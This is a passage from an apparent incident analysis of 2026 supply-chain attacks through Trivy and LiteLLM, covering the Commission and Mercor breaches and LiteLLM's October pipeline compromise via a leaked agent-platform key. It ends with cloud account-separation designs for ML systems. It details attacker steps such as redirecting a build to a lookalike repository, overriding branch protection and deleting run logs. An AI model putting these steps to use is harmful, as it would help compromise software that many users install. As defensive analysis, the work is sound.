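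CERT-EU has "high confidence" that the attack began with Trivy because the dates match, the attackers targeted the kind of cloud credentials that the altered Trivy was built to steal, and the Commission was using a compromised version at the time. The circumstantial case is strong, but CERT-EU has not published a log showing Trivy reading the key.

Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches* may supply part of the missing step. Hudson Rock, which sells intelligence about stolen credentials, obtained files that the attackers had captured. It says one file came from a Commission runner that was using Terraform, a tool that creates and changes cloud systems from written configuration. The file contained AWS keys, GitLab tokens and an SSH key. Hudson Rock describes this route as likely but doesn't establish that the theft used one of these AWS keys.

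### What the 340 GB contained

On 28 March the extortion group ShinyHunters published the Commission's data, which CERT-EU says was about 91.7 GB compressed and 340 GB uncompressed. SOCRadar also gives an uncompressed size of about 340 GB, but for all the files stolen in the campaign, with a compressed size of 153 GB. It may have taken the 340 GB figure from the Commission's case by mistake.

ShinyHunters claimed to have copies of mail servers, databases, confidential documents and contracts. CERT-EU had so far confirmed names, usernames and email addresses, along with at least 51,992 files related to outgoing email. Those files came to 2.22 GB, less than 1% of the total. Most were automated notifications, but some were bounced replies that could include messages from members of the public. CERT-EU was still analysing the databases, so the rest of the group's claim was neither confirmed nor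 ruled out.

The stolen data relates to websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service, 42 of them internal to the Commission and at least 29 of them other EU bodies. CERT-EU says these clients' data "may" be in the stolen set.

### The permissions that widened the theft

The stolen key had management rights over other AWS accounts belonging to the Commission, but CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had moved into those accounts. The known theft affected many bodies because the compromised account was part of the shared system behind many websites, and the key could read many clients' data there. A key that could read only one client's data would have limited the theft to that client.

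The attackers also had permission to create access keys for an existing user, which a permission graph represents as an edge that gives control of that user. This let them keep a second way in, though CERT-EU doesn't say whether the user had any rights that the stolen key lacked.

The management rights could have made the breach much larger. As with Hugging Face's clusters, dividing the clients' data among several accounts would not have protected it from one key that controlled them all. CERT-EU doesn't explain why the scanner could reach a key with such rights. If Hudson Rock is right about the Terraform job, the reason is probably similar to the one behind the fraud company's deploy role, since a job that builds cloud systems needs permission to change them.

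### What Mercor has confirmed

The Record reported that Mercor confirmed the incident on 1 April and called itself one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise. The most specific account is Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter dated 25 June to the experts whose information the attackers took. According to the letter, the malware let an unauthorised person into some of Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March, and that person downloaded data. Mercor says it detected the activity quickly, but the access lasted up to a week.

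The letter calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", which describes Trivy better than LiteLLM, an AI gateway. But the first date of access fits the malicious LiteLLM releases of 24 March. A class action complaint against Mercor dates the LiteLLM incident to 27 March, three days too late.

In a public statement the same day as the letter, Mercor (2026) said its investigation was complete. It said that only a "very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it had no evidence of fraudulent use. It also said that the effect on customers' information was very limited, because many customers work on their own platforms, and that no employee data was affected. Google's security firm Mandiant and other specialists helped with the investigation, but Mercor has not published their report.

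### What Lapsus$ claimed

Lapsus$, an extortion group, offered about 4 TB of data for auction. BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* itemises the listing:

- 939 GB of source code
- a 211 GB user database with CVs and personal data
- 3 TB from storage buckets, including video interviews and identity documents
- data from Tailscale, a service that connects a company's machines in a private network.

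The first three items add up to about 4.15 TB, which is consistent with the listing's total. Lapsus$ also published samples. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these included apparent Slack data, ticketing information and two videos that purportedly showed contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that the group had some real data but can't establish the total.

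Mercor has publicly confirmed a download, but not the 4 TB figure, the source code or the video archive. Neither of its June documents gives a volume. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) attributes the itemised figures to court filings and the hackers, but a court complaint can repeat a claim without adding evidence for it.

The complaint alleges that the breach put more than 40,000 people at risk. That figure is consistent with Mercor's "very limited subset", because 40,000 is 0.8% of five million. Mercor has not published its own count.

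It is also unclear how one malicious package led to so many kinds of data. Hudson Rock says Mercor's captured files contained kels for Anthropic's models, the project-management service Linear, the monitoring service Datadog and the data-job scheduler Dagster. It infers that these keys gave administrative access to Mercor's AI models and data pipelines. The Anthropic keys don't support that inference, since an ordinary API key lets someone send requests to a model at Mercor's expense but not change the model. None of the named keys directly explains the theft of 3 TB from storage buckets either.

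Source code, a database and file storage usually require different permissions, so the attackers may have had one powerful credential, or the malware may have found several narrower ones on the same machine. An attacker who copies everything on that machine gets much the same access either way. The Tailscale data might indicate a route between internal systems, or it might only be part of what the attackers took.

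### Why Meta stopped working with Mercor

In early April, Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to The Next Web, which cited reporting by WIRED. Meta was concerned about contractors' personal data, but also about Mercor's files, which could reveal how a customer selects data, instructs people to label it and trains its models. Mercor works for several competing AI companies. OpenAI was also investigating but had not paused its projects.

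Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta later ended the paused work as part of a security review. This is hard to reconcile with Mercor's June statement that all frontier labs had increased their work with it, unless Mercor wasn't counting Meta. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers in July, when Mercor was seeking investment at double its previous valuation.

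Meta's decision shows that the breach had a commercial cost. It doesn't prove that the attackers obtained Meta's training methods, since a customer may leave a supplier when it can't rule out a loss.

The table separates the documented parts of the two attacks from the inferred ones.

| Step | European Commission | Mercor |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software got in | Compromised Trivy, documented by CERT-EU | Malicious LiteLLM, confirmed by Mercor |
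| Attackers obtained a credential | AWS key documented; Trivy as its source assessed with high confidence | Theft of credentials likely; the particular keys inferred by Hudson Rock |
| The credential opened stored data | Documented by CERT-EU | Access and download confirmed; the route between systems unpublished |
| Data taken | 340 GB published, contents partly analysed | Some personal data confirmed; 4 TB claimed by Lapsus$ |

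### CloudSEK's reconstruction of August 2026

On 11 August CloudSEK, a threat intelligence company, published a list of organisations whose secrets the campaign might have exposed. It had obtained, from what it called its intelligence sources, files that the attackers had captured. CloudSEK reported more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 potentially exposed CI/CD pipelines. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* repeated the 434,000 figure as a count of pipelines.

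CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that the total of 434,000 counts captured files and thefts of data, not distinct pipelines or jobs. One file corresponds roughly to one run of a job, so a pipeline that runs every hour could produce 24 files in a day. CloudSEK lists 5,642 runs for the telecoms company Orange. The number of separate pipelines is unknown, but it is probably far below that total.

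Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) supports this reading with an exact count of the files in an archive the company obtained. Many of the files are runner dumps, which are copies of the settings and secrets available to a job while it ran.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 433,909 | Files in the archive | Hudson Rock |
| 118,829 | Runner dumps matched to a company | Hudson Rock |
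| 2,488 | Company domains matched to those dumps | Hudson Rock |
| More than 2,500 | Organisations potentially exposed | CloudSEK |
| 2,188 | Organisations in the record-level data | SOCRadar |

The Hacker News originally put "2,100+" in its headline, which fits SOCRadar's 2,188. SOCRadar attributes the gap between its count and CloudSEK's to differences in which records carry usable identifiers. The three companies probably worked from much the same stolen material, so their similar totals are not independent measurements. All three also sell services that help customers find such exposures.

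Matching a file to its owner can go wrong. In one dump, the developer's email address belonged to SiriusXM, but the server names belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz. A warning based on the email address would have gone to the wrong security team. CloudSEK says it checks ownership in two ways, withholds a match if the two results disagree and otherwise uses the lower confidence rating. SOCRadar reports that 56% of its records have a high rating, 39% medium and 6% low.

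Many other dumps contain secrets but nothing that identifies the owner. As GitGuardian (2026) points out, nobody can notify those organisations, so a company's absence from the list doesn't show that it was unaffected. GitGuardian is less reliable on timing, because it attributes all 2,488 organisations to LiteLLM's supposed 40 minutes on PyPI. Most of the exposure seems to have come from Trivy, since nearly all of SOCRadar's records predate the LiteLLM releases, the earliest being from 18:05 UTC on 19 March.

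### Why exposure does not prove a breach

A high-confidence match on CloudSEK's list refers to whose system a file came from, not to whether the file contained a secret or whether anyone used it. Volkswagen, for example, has a high rating and 2,242 runs on the list but no exposed secrets. A large number of secrets can also be misleading. SOCRadar found one record with 3,459 secrets in only six files, which may reflect a few very long dumps.

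An exposed secret can lead to data theft only if it gives access to data worth taking and someone uses it before it expires or the owner replaces it. Temporary credentials may expire before anyone uses them. SOCRadar counted 321 organisations with exposed AWS access keys, about 15% of its records, and 157 with exposed OpenAI keys. The AWS keys are the closest match to the Commission's case, but it is unclear from the count how many were still valid or could read stored data.

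CloudSEK recommends calling an organisation exposed if evidence links it to an affected artefact, probably compromised if the malware ran or could read credentials there, and a confirmed victim only if someone has verified malicious execution, data theft or unauthorised access. Even a confirmed victim may not have lost data, since malware can run on a disposable runner without anyone reaching the company's data, so a claim that attackers stole a data lake needs evidence that they read it.

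The Commission's evidence included alerts from its own systems, keys the attackers had created and a published data set. There is less evidence in other cases. Hudson Rock found captured secrets from the financial data company S&P Global, and the company later appeared on the leak site of the Vect ransomware group. Hudson Rock says in one place that these secrets "directly fueled" the extortion, but elsewhere describes that route only as likely. Some of the secrets were temporary AWS tokens, and Vect claims to have stolen 250 GB. The order of events makes a connection plausible but doesn't show which credential, if any, Vect used.

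Companies should replace an exposed secret without waiting for proof. TechRadar reported that some credentials from the campaign still worked nearly five months later, and the FBI warned in July that criminals were likely to use stolen credentials long after the attack. SOCRadar saw a broker offering the campaign's data on Telegram. GitGuardian suggests planting honeytokens, false credentials that alert their owner when someone tries them. An alert would show that someone was trying stolen secrets, even if no researcher had identified the company.

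### Whether anyone altered models or features

None of these accounts reports an altered model, feature store or training set. At the Commission, CERT-EU found that the attackers had not tampered with any websites, and it mentions no machine-learning systems. In its statements, Mercor describes data that someone downloaded, but doesn't say whether the intruder could also write to its storage or whether investigators checked the training data for changes.

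Attackers did alter other companies' software during the campaign. According to The Hacker News, the security company Checkmarx said credentials from the Trivy attack had let attackers into its GitHub repositories and led to the publication of malicious artefacts. On 27 March, someone published two malicious versions of a Python package from Telnyx, a communications company. Telnyx said its platform and customer data were not compromised.

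The lack of reports about altered training data is weak evidence that none was altered. Extortion groups advertise stolen files to get paid, so thefts often become public, but someone who had changed a few hundred training records would have no reason to announce it. Mercor's customers could check for changes by comparing their data sets with copies they received before 24 March. For anything delivered during the following week, they would need records that the intruder could not have changed.

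## LiteLLM, October 2026: from an agent service into the release pipeline

On 21 October 2026, seven months after the malicious releases that led to Mercor's breach, an attacker published another malicious version of LiteLLM. In March the attackers had uploaded their packages directly to PyPI, and LiteLLM then rebuilt its release pipeline to prevent a repeat. In October the attacker used the rebuilt pipeline to build version 1.107.0 with malware in it, sign it, and publish it on PyPI and in two Docker image registries.

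### What LiteLLM rebuilt after March

LiteLLM stopped all releases for a week after the March attack. According to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*, the notes for the first version to follow, it used the week for a forensic review with Mandiant and the security company Veria Labs, and rebuilt the release pipeline from scratch. LiteLLM announced the new design on 30 March:

- Security scans and unit tests ran in isolated environments, away from the release credentials.
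- The release jobs moved to a repository of their own.
- The release job used Trusted Publishing's short-lived credentials for PyPI.
- Nobody could point the tag of a published Docker release at a different image. LiteLLM still had to extend this rule to GitHub's container registry.
- LiteLLM signed its release images so that customers could check who had made them.

In *April Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaffer said LiteLLM had begun moving the stages of its pipeline into isolated environments. They also wanted to rely less on any single credential. In October, one GitHub token was enough to bypass most of the new controls.

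### A leaked key and an agent platform

LiteLLM took two days to work out how the attacker had got in. On the day of the attack, it knew only that someone had used three engineers' GitHub accounts, apparently with stolen tokens (The Hacker News, *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, 2026). It then suspected that the tokens came from the logs of an internal LiteLLM gateway exposed to the internet (*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a Korean summary, 2026). On 23 October, Jensen and Wang replaced both versions with a full account and warned that some earlier updates were wrong. Their account is the best available, although it is the company's own.

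The attack began on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM mistakenly committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental service that ran AI coding agents. LiteLLM noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but it never revoked the master key. Overwriting a commit doesn't reliably remove it from GitHub, and Jensen and Wang's account links to the overwritten one. Someone may also have copied the key before LiteLLM noticed.

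The key still worked on 10 October, 136 days later, when the attacker used it to enter the agent platform. The platform held a GitHub token because the agents wrote code and opened pull requests. LiteLLM had come to use such agents regularly. On the day of the leak, it had published a post about a background agent built to handle 30% of its backlog.

LiteLLM gave the platform the personal token of an owner of its GitHub organisation, which carried owner rights over every repository. To open a pull request, an agent only needs to write to a branch of one repository and propose a merge, and LiteLLM could have set up a service account with only those rights. The owner's token came from GitHub's command-line program, which gets its tokens after a two-factor login. According to Jensen and Wang, anyone holding such a token also bypasses the further identity check that GitHub normally requires before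 sensitive changes.

In a permission graph, the agent platform therefore had an edge to the organisation's owner, and through the owner to everything LiteLLM kept on GitHub. Someone auditing only the release pipeline could easily have missed this edge, because the platform wasn't used to make releases.

A narrower token would have helped, but perhaps not enough. The attacker next added commits to throwaway branches, which started jobs that sent out the secrets they received. A token that lets an agent write to branches may also let a thief start such jobs, as the repository tokens did at PyTorch. A company that gives agents write access therefore also has to keep valuable secrets away from jobs on unreviewed branches.

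### How the owner's rights undid the controls

The attacker ran these jobs in two repositories on 10 October. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) puts the commits between 22:11 and 22:12 UTC. The jobs gave the attacker the personal GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker also obtained tokens for several other internal systems and searched those systems for more keys, mainly for AI model providers.

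Eleven days later, the attacker turned to the release repository. Its jobs fetched LiteLLM's source code from BerriAI/litellm, and the attacker wanted them to fetch it from Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike repository with an extra hyphen.

The attacker first tried to make this change through an ordinary proposal, but failed because LiteLLM allowed very few people to approve changes to the release repository. The attacker then used the owner's token to override and disable the restrictions, and pushed the change directly. Jensen and Wang describe this as the noisier option because it leaves conspicuous entries in GitHub's audit log.

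| Control | What happened in October |
|---|---|
| Isolated test environments | The attacker started new jobs and took the secrets they received |
| Separate release repository | The owner's token covered this repository too |
| Restricted approvals in the release repository | They blocked an ordinary change, but the owner's token switched them off |
| Short-lived PyPI credential | The genuine release job obtained one and published the attacker's package |
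| Signed images | The pipeline signed the malicious image |
| Fixed Docker release tags | They didn't apply, because the attacker published a new version |

The approval limit was the only control that delayed the attacker. It would have been more useful if disabling it had automatically paused publishing. The attacker changed the release repository between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC, and the malicious package appeared at 11:39, so LiteLLM had at least half an hour to stop it. An alert alone might have gone unread, because it was between three and five in the morning in the Pacific time zone, which LiteLLM uses in its account.

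On 21 October, before the investigation was complete, LiteLLM said the attacker had to get past "multiple independent security controls". The later account doesn't support the word "independent", because an organisation owner could change the rules in both repositories. Protecting against a stolen owner token requires at least one control that the owner can't change. For example, a company could keep the final permission to publish in a separate account that no GitHub owner can administer.

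### Two tokens for a two-person rule

Normally, LiteLLM required an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account to approve it. That account was locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, so an attacker elsewhere could not have used it just by copying a token.

LiteLLM had relaxed this rule in the week of the attack because it was releasing many more versions than usual, including backports (fixes applied to older versions). To speed up the work, it let any engineer start a release and any other engineer approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step.

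Two-person approval is meant to stop one dishonest or careless person from publishing alone. But GitHub can check only that two accounts have acted, and here one attacker controlled both, having stolen their credentials through LiteLLM's CI jobs. The rule would have offered more protection if the two credentials had been hard to steal together. PyTorch's weekly job had combined two such tokens in 2023.

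The stronger rule might not have stopped the release. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove it, because the device protected the approving account but not the setting that required its approval. They think the attacker used the two engineers' tokens to avoid further suspicious entries in the audit log. The device rule would at least have forced the attacker to make another conspicuous change.

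The attacker may not have known about the relaxed rule in advance. LiteLLM's account doesn't say whether the eleven-day wait was deliberate.

The pressure to release quickly came partly from heavy maintenance work. LiteLLM (2026) says release engineers spent most of three weeks in October building and testing backports. The company finished a fix for a critical flaw in its enterprise software on 6 October, and then had to publish every new release twice, once with the fix for enterprise customers and once without it for the public. LiteLLM doesn't blame this work for the relaxed approval, but the two overlapped.

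### Publication, detection and removal on 21 October

The following times combine The Hacker News' timeline with Jensen and Wang's account.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08–11:08 | Attacker overrides the branch protection and redirects the pipeline |
| 11:39–11:40 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious images appear on Docker Hub and GitHub's container registry |
| 11:53–11:54 | Attacker deletes the records of the staging and production runs |
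| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker images |

The package was available for about an hour and three quarters, and the images for just over two and a half hours. Removing the images took longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to its Docker registry. A company that releases software automatically at any hour needs someone on call who can withdraw it.

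Customers who used the official Docker image were safe in March, but in October the image itself was malicious. It was also available under the general tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable", which move to new versions as they come out. Anyone who deployed from one of these tags during that period could have received the malware without choosing version 1.107.0. Customers who had pinned an earlier, clean image by its content hash kept running it.

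The malware ran whenever Python started, as one of the March versions had. It collected cloud credentials, private keys, browser data and login files for AI coding tools. It could also extract the model settings and provider credentials saved in a LiteLLM gateway. A second component checked every hour for more code to run. Replacing the stolen keys was not enough, because malware left on the machine could steal the new ones too. The Korean summary advised users to delete the malicious files before reinstalling a clean version.

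Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads and says the attack may have hit tens of thousands of users. As in March, the download count does not measure the number of victims. Wiz had more direct evidence that, within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen AWS credentials to see which of Amazon's AI models they could access.

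### The deleted run records

A run record lists what a pipeline job did, when it ran and who started it. The attacker deleted run records on 10 October, minutes after the jobs that stole the engineers' tokens, and again on 21 October, about 15 minutes after the malicious package appeared.

LiteLLM could still establish when the deleted runs had taken place, so other evidence must have survived. One likely source is the organisation's audit log, which GitHub keeps separately from the run records. But deleting the records would have slowed anyone trying to find out what the jobs had done.

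The first deletion was also a missed warning. Engineers rarely have a good reason to delete the record of a job that finished a few minutes earlier, especially one on a throwaway branch. If LiteLLM had alerted someone outside the engineering team to every such deletion, it might have found the stolen tokens eleven days before the malicious release. The alerts would have had to come from a system that an organisation owner couldn't silence.

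### Why the malicious release carried genuine signatures

A signature on an image confirms that someone with LiteLLM's key, or a job allowed to use it, signed that exact image. LiteLLM's genuine release job did the signing, so the attacker didn't need to forge anything. Trusted Publishing also worked as designed. PyPI gave a publishing credential to the trusted job but could not detect that the job had fetched its source code from the wrong repository.

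OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026) reports that each ready-to-install package contained three files that were not in LiteLLM's real source code for version 1.107.0. An independent service could have compared the package with that source before publication and blocked the release when it found the extra files. LiteLLM had made the same sort of comparison after March, when it checked its older releases. The comparison has to cover every form of the package. The Hacker News notes that the source archive had no malicious files, only an altered project configuration.

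A provenance record might also have caught the attack, but only if it named the repository that supplied the source code. Many records name the repository whose pipeline built the package. Here that was LiteLLM's genuine release repository, so a customer checking for that name would have accepted the malware. With the source repository's name, a customer could have compared Berri-AI/litellm with the expected BerriAI/litellm. Software should make that comparison, because a person could easily miss the hyphen.

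Even then, the provenance record has to come from something the attacker can't control. Someone who can edit a release job may be able to make it record the expected repository while building from another. In March, LiteLLM had listed provenance records among its plans.

### Why the private enterprise release was unaffected

On 6 October, LiteLLM set up a temporary private registry to distribute a critical fix to enterprise customers first. The fix closed a flaw that let an outsider who could reach a gateway take administrator rights and, on some installations, run code on the host. LiteLLM feared that attackers would use AI models to find the flaw by studying a public patch.

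LiteLLM built, tested and published its private releases separately from its public ones. The attacker's release went only to the public registries, so customers running the private release didn't receive it. But LiteLLM had struggled to reach all its enterprise customers, and any who still used the public packages or images could have installed the malware.

Timing may have helped too. LiteLLM had planned to publish the fix openly around 20 October, the day before the attack, but did so a week later than planned. If it had kept to the plan, some customers might have gone back to the public releases by the time of the attack.

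The attacker had owner rights over all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories and may also have been able to alter the private release. The customers were safe because that release was published separately, but this does not show that the private registry could have withstood a direct attack.

### LiteLLM's explanation and its changes through November

Jensen and Wang see the attack mainly as an example of what can happen when a company fails to rotate an exposed key. Revoking the key in May would have stopped this attacker, but the owner's token would have remained in the agent platform, where another leaked key or a software flaw could have exposed it. The token's excessive rights seem to be the more serious fault, because they made every later control depend on the security of an experimental service.

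LiteLLM's *What we are changing after October 21*, published on 30 October, returned to the failure of the March hardening and committed to further changes. By then LiteLLM had taken emergency measures: locking its public registries, cutting their trust links to its GitHub organisation, and removing every member of that organisation except one account it was confident the attacker had not touched. This time it assumed that the attacker had copied every credential, so it began revoking them all, including those for outside suppliers.

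It also replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* says customers should now trust the old key only for images published before the malicious release. Software that checks only the signature will still accept the malicious image. LiteLLM warns that one common checking tool passes an image if it matches any key on the customer's list, so leaving an outdated key there can undo the stricter check.

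Since 15 November LiteLLM has had no permanent signing key. Each release run receives a short-lived certificate tied to the release job on the repository's main branch. This prevents an attacker from stealing a key and signing images elsewhere. The change would probably not have exposed the October release, which came from the genuine job. But the new system also records each signature in a public log, which a GitHub owner can't erase by deleting run records.

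LiteLLM's *Release Cycle* now schedules stable releases for Tuesday mornings instead of Saturdays, after a day of testing with the code frozen. This should make an unexpected release easier to notice, though LiteLLM can still publish urgent fixes at other times. In *Release cadence changes and an LTS version pilot*, LiteLLM also announced a one-month trial of a version with long-term support. If more customers stay on one supported version, LiteLLM may need fewer backports and have less reason to relax its approvals.

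A permanent private registry opened on 12 November. On 23 November LiteLLM reported that the security company Trail of Bits had finished reviewing its code under a programme run with OpenAI. LiteLLM said fixes would follow over three to four weeks. The review covered vulnerabilities in LiteLLM's software, but the October attacker had got in with a valid key.

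## Separate accounts for development, production and data

A stolen key does less damage if it works in only one part of a company's systems. Cloud providers therefore advise customers to divide those systems among several accounts. AWS describes an account as a container for resources, with a boundary that isolates them and limits the damage when something goes wrong.

In Google Cloud, the nearest equivalent of a separate account is a project. In Databricks, a data and machine learning platform, people and jobs run code in workspaces, and catalogs hold data and models. In every case, some code, models and data must cross these boundaries for the company to release anything, and an attacker may be able to use the same routes.

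### Three reference designs

AWS's *Governing the ML lifecycle at scale, Part 1* recommends giving each machine-learning team separate accounts for development, testing and production. Other accounts hold the data lake, the rules on who may use its data, and a feature store that all teams share.

CI/CD pipelines and the model registry go in their own accounts. AWS's *Advanced OUs*, a guide to grouping accounts, gives two reasons to separate pipelines from the applications they release. A pipeline has to write to the store of finished packages, while production only needs to read from it. A pipeline also needs access to both test and production systems, so running it inside the production account would require connecting that account to the test systems.

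In AWS's current guidance, a trained model moves between accounts in four steps:

1. A data scientist trains the model in the development account and approves it in that account's registry.
2. An automated function copies the model to a central registry.
3. An engineer approves the model for testing, and the pipeline installs it in the test account.
4. A governance officer reviews the test results and approves the model for production, where the pipeline installs it.

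Databricks recommends moving the training code, rather than the trained model, from development to production. Data scientists write the code in development, and a pipeline tests it in staging, often on a small part of the data. The code then trains the model again in production, on production data. If the new model passes validation, it gets the label "Challenger". If it also beats the current "Champion", it takes over that label. The process is automatic unless the company adds an approval step. Batch prediction jobs use whichever model has the "Champion" label, so anyone with permission to move the label can replace the model those jobs use.

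Google Cloud separates an interactive environment for experiments from non-production and production environments. Pipeline code moves between them when someone merges it into the matching branch of a repository. A data scientist submits the code and a data engineer has to approve it.

| | AWS | Databricks | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moves into production | Approved model, sometimes with its training pipeline | Training code | Pipeline code |
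| Who writes to the lake | The teams that produce the data | Production jobs | Data owners, in separate projects |
| Who writes features | Data scientists, from development accounts | Production jobs, in the production catalog | The pipeline in each environment |
| Where logs go | Central observability accounts | A tracking server for each environment, with monitoring results in the production catalog | One central logging project |

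The shared feature store is a weak point in the AWS design. Data scientists save new features there from their development accounts so that other teams can reuse them. If a production endpoint reads those features, an attacker in a development account may be able to change live predictions without entering the production account. It would be safer for data scientists to write to a development copy, and for a production job to compute the shared version from reviewed code.

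Databricks avoids that problem but keeps monitoring results in the same catalog as production data. A company using this design needs separate permissions for the monitoring tables. Otherwise, a compromised production job might alter the results that would reveal the compromise.

### Reaching 56 resources, or none

Suppose a company has 12 model endpoints, 40 feature tables, a data lake with three zones (raw, cleaned and training data) and one log store. That makes 12 + 40 + 3 + 1 = 56 production resources.

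At first the company keeps everything in one account, and all its pipeline jobs use one deployment role that can change anything there. An attacker compromises a test job through a tool that the job runs. Mandiant's *Proactive Defense* (2026) lists security scanners and AI developer tools among attackers' targets. The attacker can then use the deployment role to change all 56 resources in the account.

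The company then separates its environments. The new figures depend on these assumptions:

- Test jobs run in a development account on made-up data, and no production role trusts that account.
- Release jobs run on separate runners, build from reviewed code and reuse no files from test jobs.
- Each endpoint has its own release role. It also has its own serving role, which can read the four feature tables that the endpoint uses.
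- The data team runs the jobs that fill the lake, compute features and train models. It deploys them from a separate GitHub organisation with different owners.
- Endpoints can add entries to the log store but cannot read, change or delete any. Adding an entry does not count as reaching the store, and no job trains models or computes features from the entries.

| What the attacker controls | Path | Can change | Can only read |
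|---|---|---|---|
| Test job, before separation | Test job → shared deployment role → everything | 56 | 0 |
| Test job, after separation | Test job → development account | 0 | 0 |
| One service's release job | Release job → endpoint → serving role → tables | 1 endpoint | 4 tables |
| Owner of the services' GitHub organisation | Owner → 12 release jobs → 12 endpoints → serving roles → tables | 12 endpoints | Up to 40 tables |

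The release job can read the tables because it decides what code the endpoint runs, and that code has the serving role's permissions. The owner can rewrite all 12 release jobs and switch off their approval rules, as the attacker did with an owner's token at LiteLLM in October. The 12 endpoints use four tables each, so they could together cover all 40. Separation has therefore cut the number of resources a stolen owner token can change from 56 to 12, but the thief may still be able to copy every feature table.

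The figures change with the assumptions. If a release job reused build files from its service's test job, the test job could reach five resources instead of none. If the data team used the same GitHub organisation as everyone else, the organisation's owner could change 55 resources, all but the log store.

The separate accounts protect production from the test job, but they do little to limit the release jobs, which all need access to the production account. Each release job can change only one endpoint because it has its own narrow role.

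### Whether data scientists need production data

Made-up records may not be enough to build a useful model. A fraud model, for example, has to learn from real fraud. In one of its designs, AWS accepts that data scientists need production data in their own account, and tells customers to treat that data as they would in production. An attacker who gets into such an account may be unable to change the live model but could still copy the customer records used to train it.

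Databricks prefers that data scientists have read-only access to production data, which also lets them study the live model's predictions and compare that model with a new one. But if each data scientist in the example could read everything, one stolen login would expose all 43 resources (40 tables and three lake zones). Limiting access to the four tables and one zone that a project needs would reduce that to five. The company should grant this access to named people, because granting it to the whole development account would also let the test job read the data.

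Google Cloud lets data scientists copy source data into the interactive environment, but they can't write to the source or transfer data out of the environment. It also disables file downloads from their notebooks. These limits make a large theft harder, though anyone who can display a record can still copy it by hand.

When read-only access isn't possible, Databricks suggests putting a snapshot of production data in the development catalog. If a production job writes the snapshot, nobody in development needs production permissions. But an exact copy is as sensitive as the original and would not appear among the 56 production resources, so the test job could expose the data of every customer in the copy even if it could reach none of those resources.

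The company can reduce this risk by masking the copy, which means removing or replacing details that identify people. A masked copy is good enough for checking that code runs but harder to train on, because masking can remove information that the model needs. The fraud model, for example, counts payments per card, so the company would have to replace each card number with the same false number every time. Even then, someone who knew when and where a customer had shopped might recognise the pattern of payments.

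Promoting training code avoids some of these difficulties. Databricks' *Model deployment patterns* recommends it in most situations, partly because production can then train on data that developers aren't allowed to see. The data scientist writes the code using a sample, and after a review the production training job runs it on the full data. Reviewers can read the code, whereas nobody can reliably find a backdoor by inspecting a trained model's weights. If the company promotes models instead, production relies on a file from the company's least protected environment, and that file may run code.

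This approach has its own risks. The approved code runs with access to all the training data, so if reviewers miss a malicious package, its author gets that access. Data scientists also need to see the training results, because they are the most likely to recognise a faulty model. If the training job prints sample records in its log, customer data may end up back in development.

Promoting models makes more sense when training is very expensive or hard to repeat. Databricks also describes a compromise in which a company trains the model on the full production data in staging, then moves it to production. The company would have to protect staging as strictly as production, because staging would hold the same data and create the model file that production loads.

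| Approach | What an attacker in development could copy | What crosses into production | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Whatever the stolen login can read | Nothing | Someone has to keep each person's permissions narrow |
| Masked copy | Masked records | Nothing | The data may be less useful for training |
| Promoting code | The sample used to write the code | Reviewed training code | The company trains the model more than once |
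| Promoting models | The full training data | A trained model | Automatic retraining is harder to arrange |

The first two approaches cover only data access, so a company still has to combine them with one of the others to release a model. In the example, test jobs could use made-up records, a few data scientists could read the tables for their own projects, and the final training could run in production. This would give data scientists the real data they need while keeping it out of automated tests.

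### What joins the environments again

Permissions can connect accounts that look separate in a diagram. Unit 42's *Cloud Cybersecurity Research* describes how an attacker could have reached production from a development environment that contained no production systems. Development users could assume roles in the production account, and the two environments shared credentials and code repositories.

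Some of these connections exist by default. A group of AWS accounts has a management account, which controls the others. When a company creates a new account in the group, AWS sets up a role that lets users of the management account enter it. An attacker with permission to use that role in every account could reach all 56 resources in the example, including the log store. Many companies start with one account for experiments, and AWS advises them to create a new management account instead of using the old one.

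A central data team may have similar reach. AWS's *Navigating multi-account deployments in Amazon SageMaker Unified Studio* describes a governance account that can create resources in the accounts of business units such as finance and marketing. Administrators can assign each type of project to a fixed account or let users choose from a list. AWS recommends a fixed account when production resources must stay in particular accounts.

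Shared model registries also connect the accounts. In one AWS design, development accounts can create and update entries in a central registry, and data scientists store the model files in the shared account. If the data scientists can still write to those files after approval, an attacker in development could replace an approved model, as in IBM's tests of SageMaker. To prevent this, the company can copy each approved file to storage that developers cannot change and record its content hash. The automatic copying in AWS's four-step process would help if nothing except the copying function could write to the central store.

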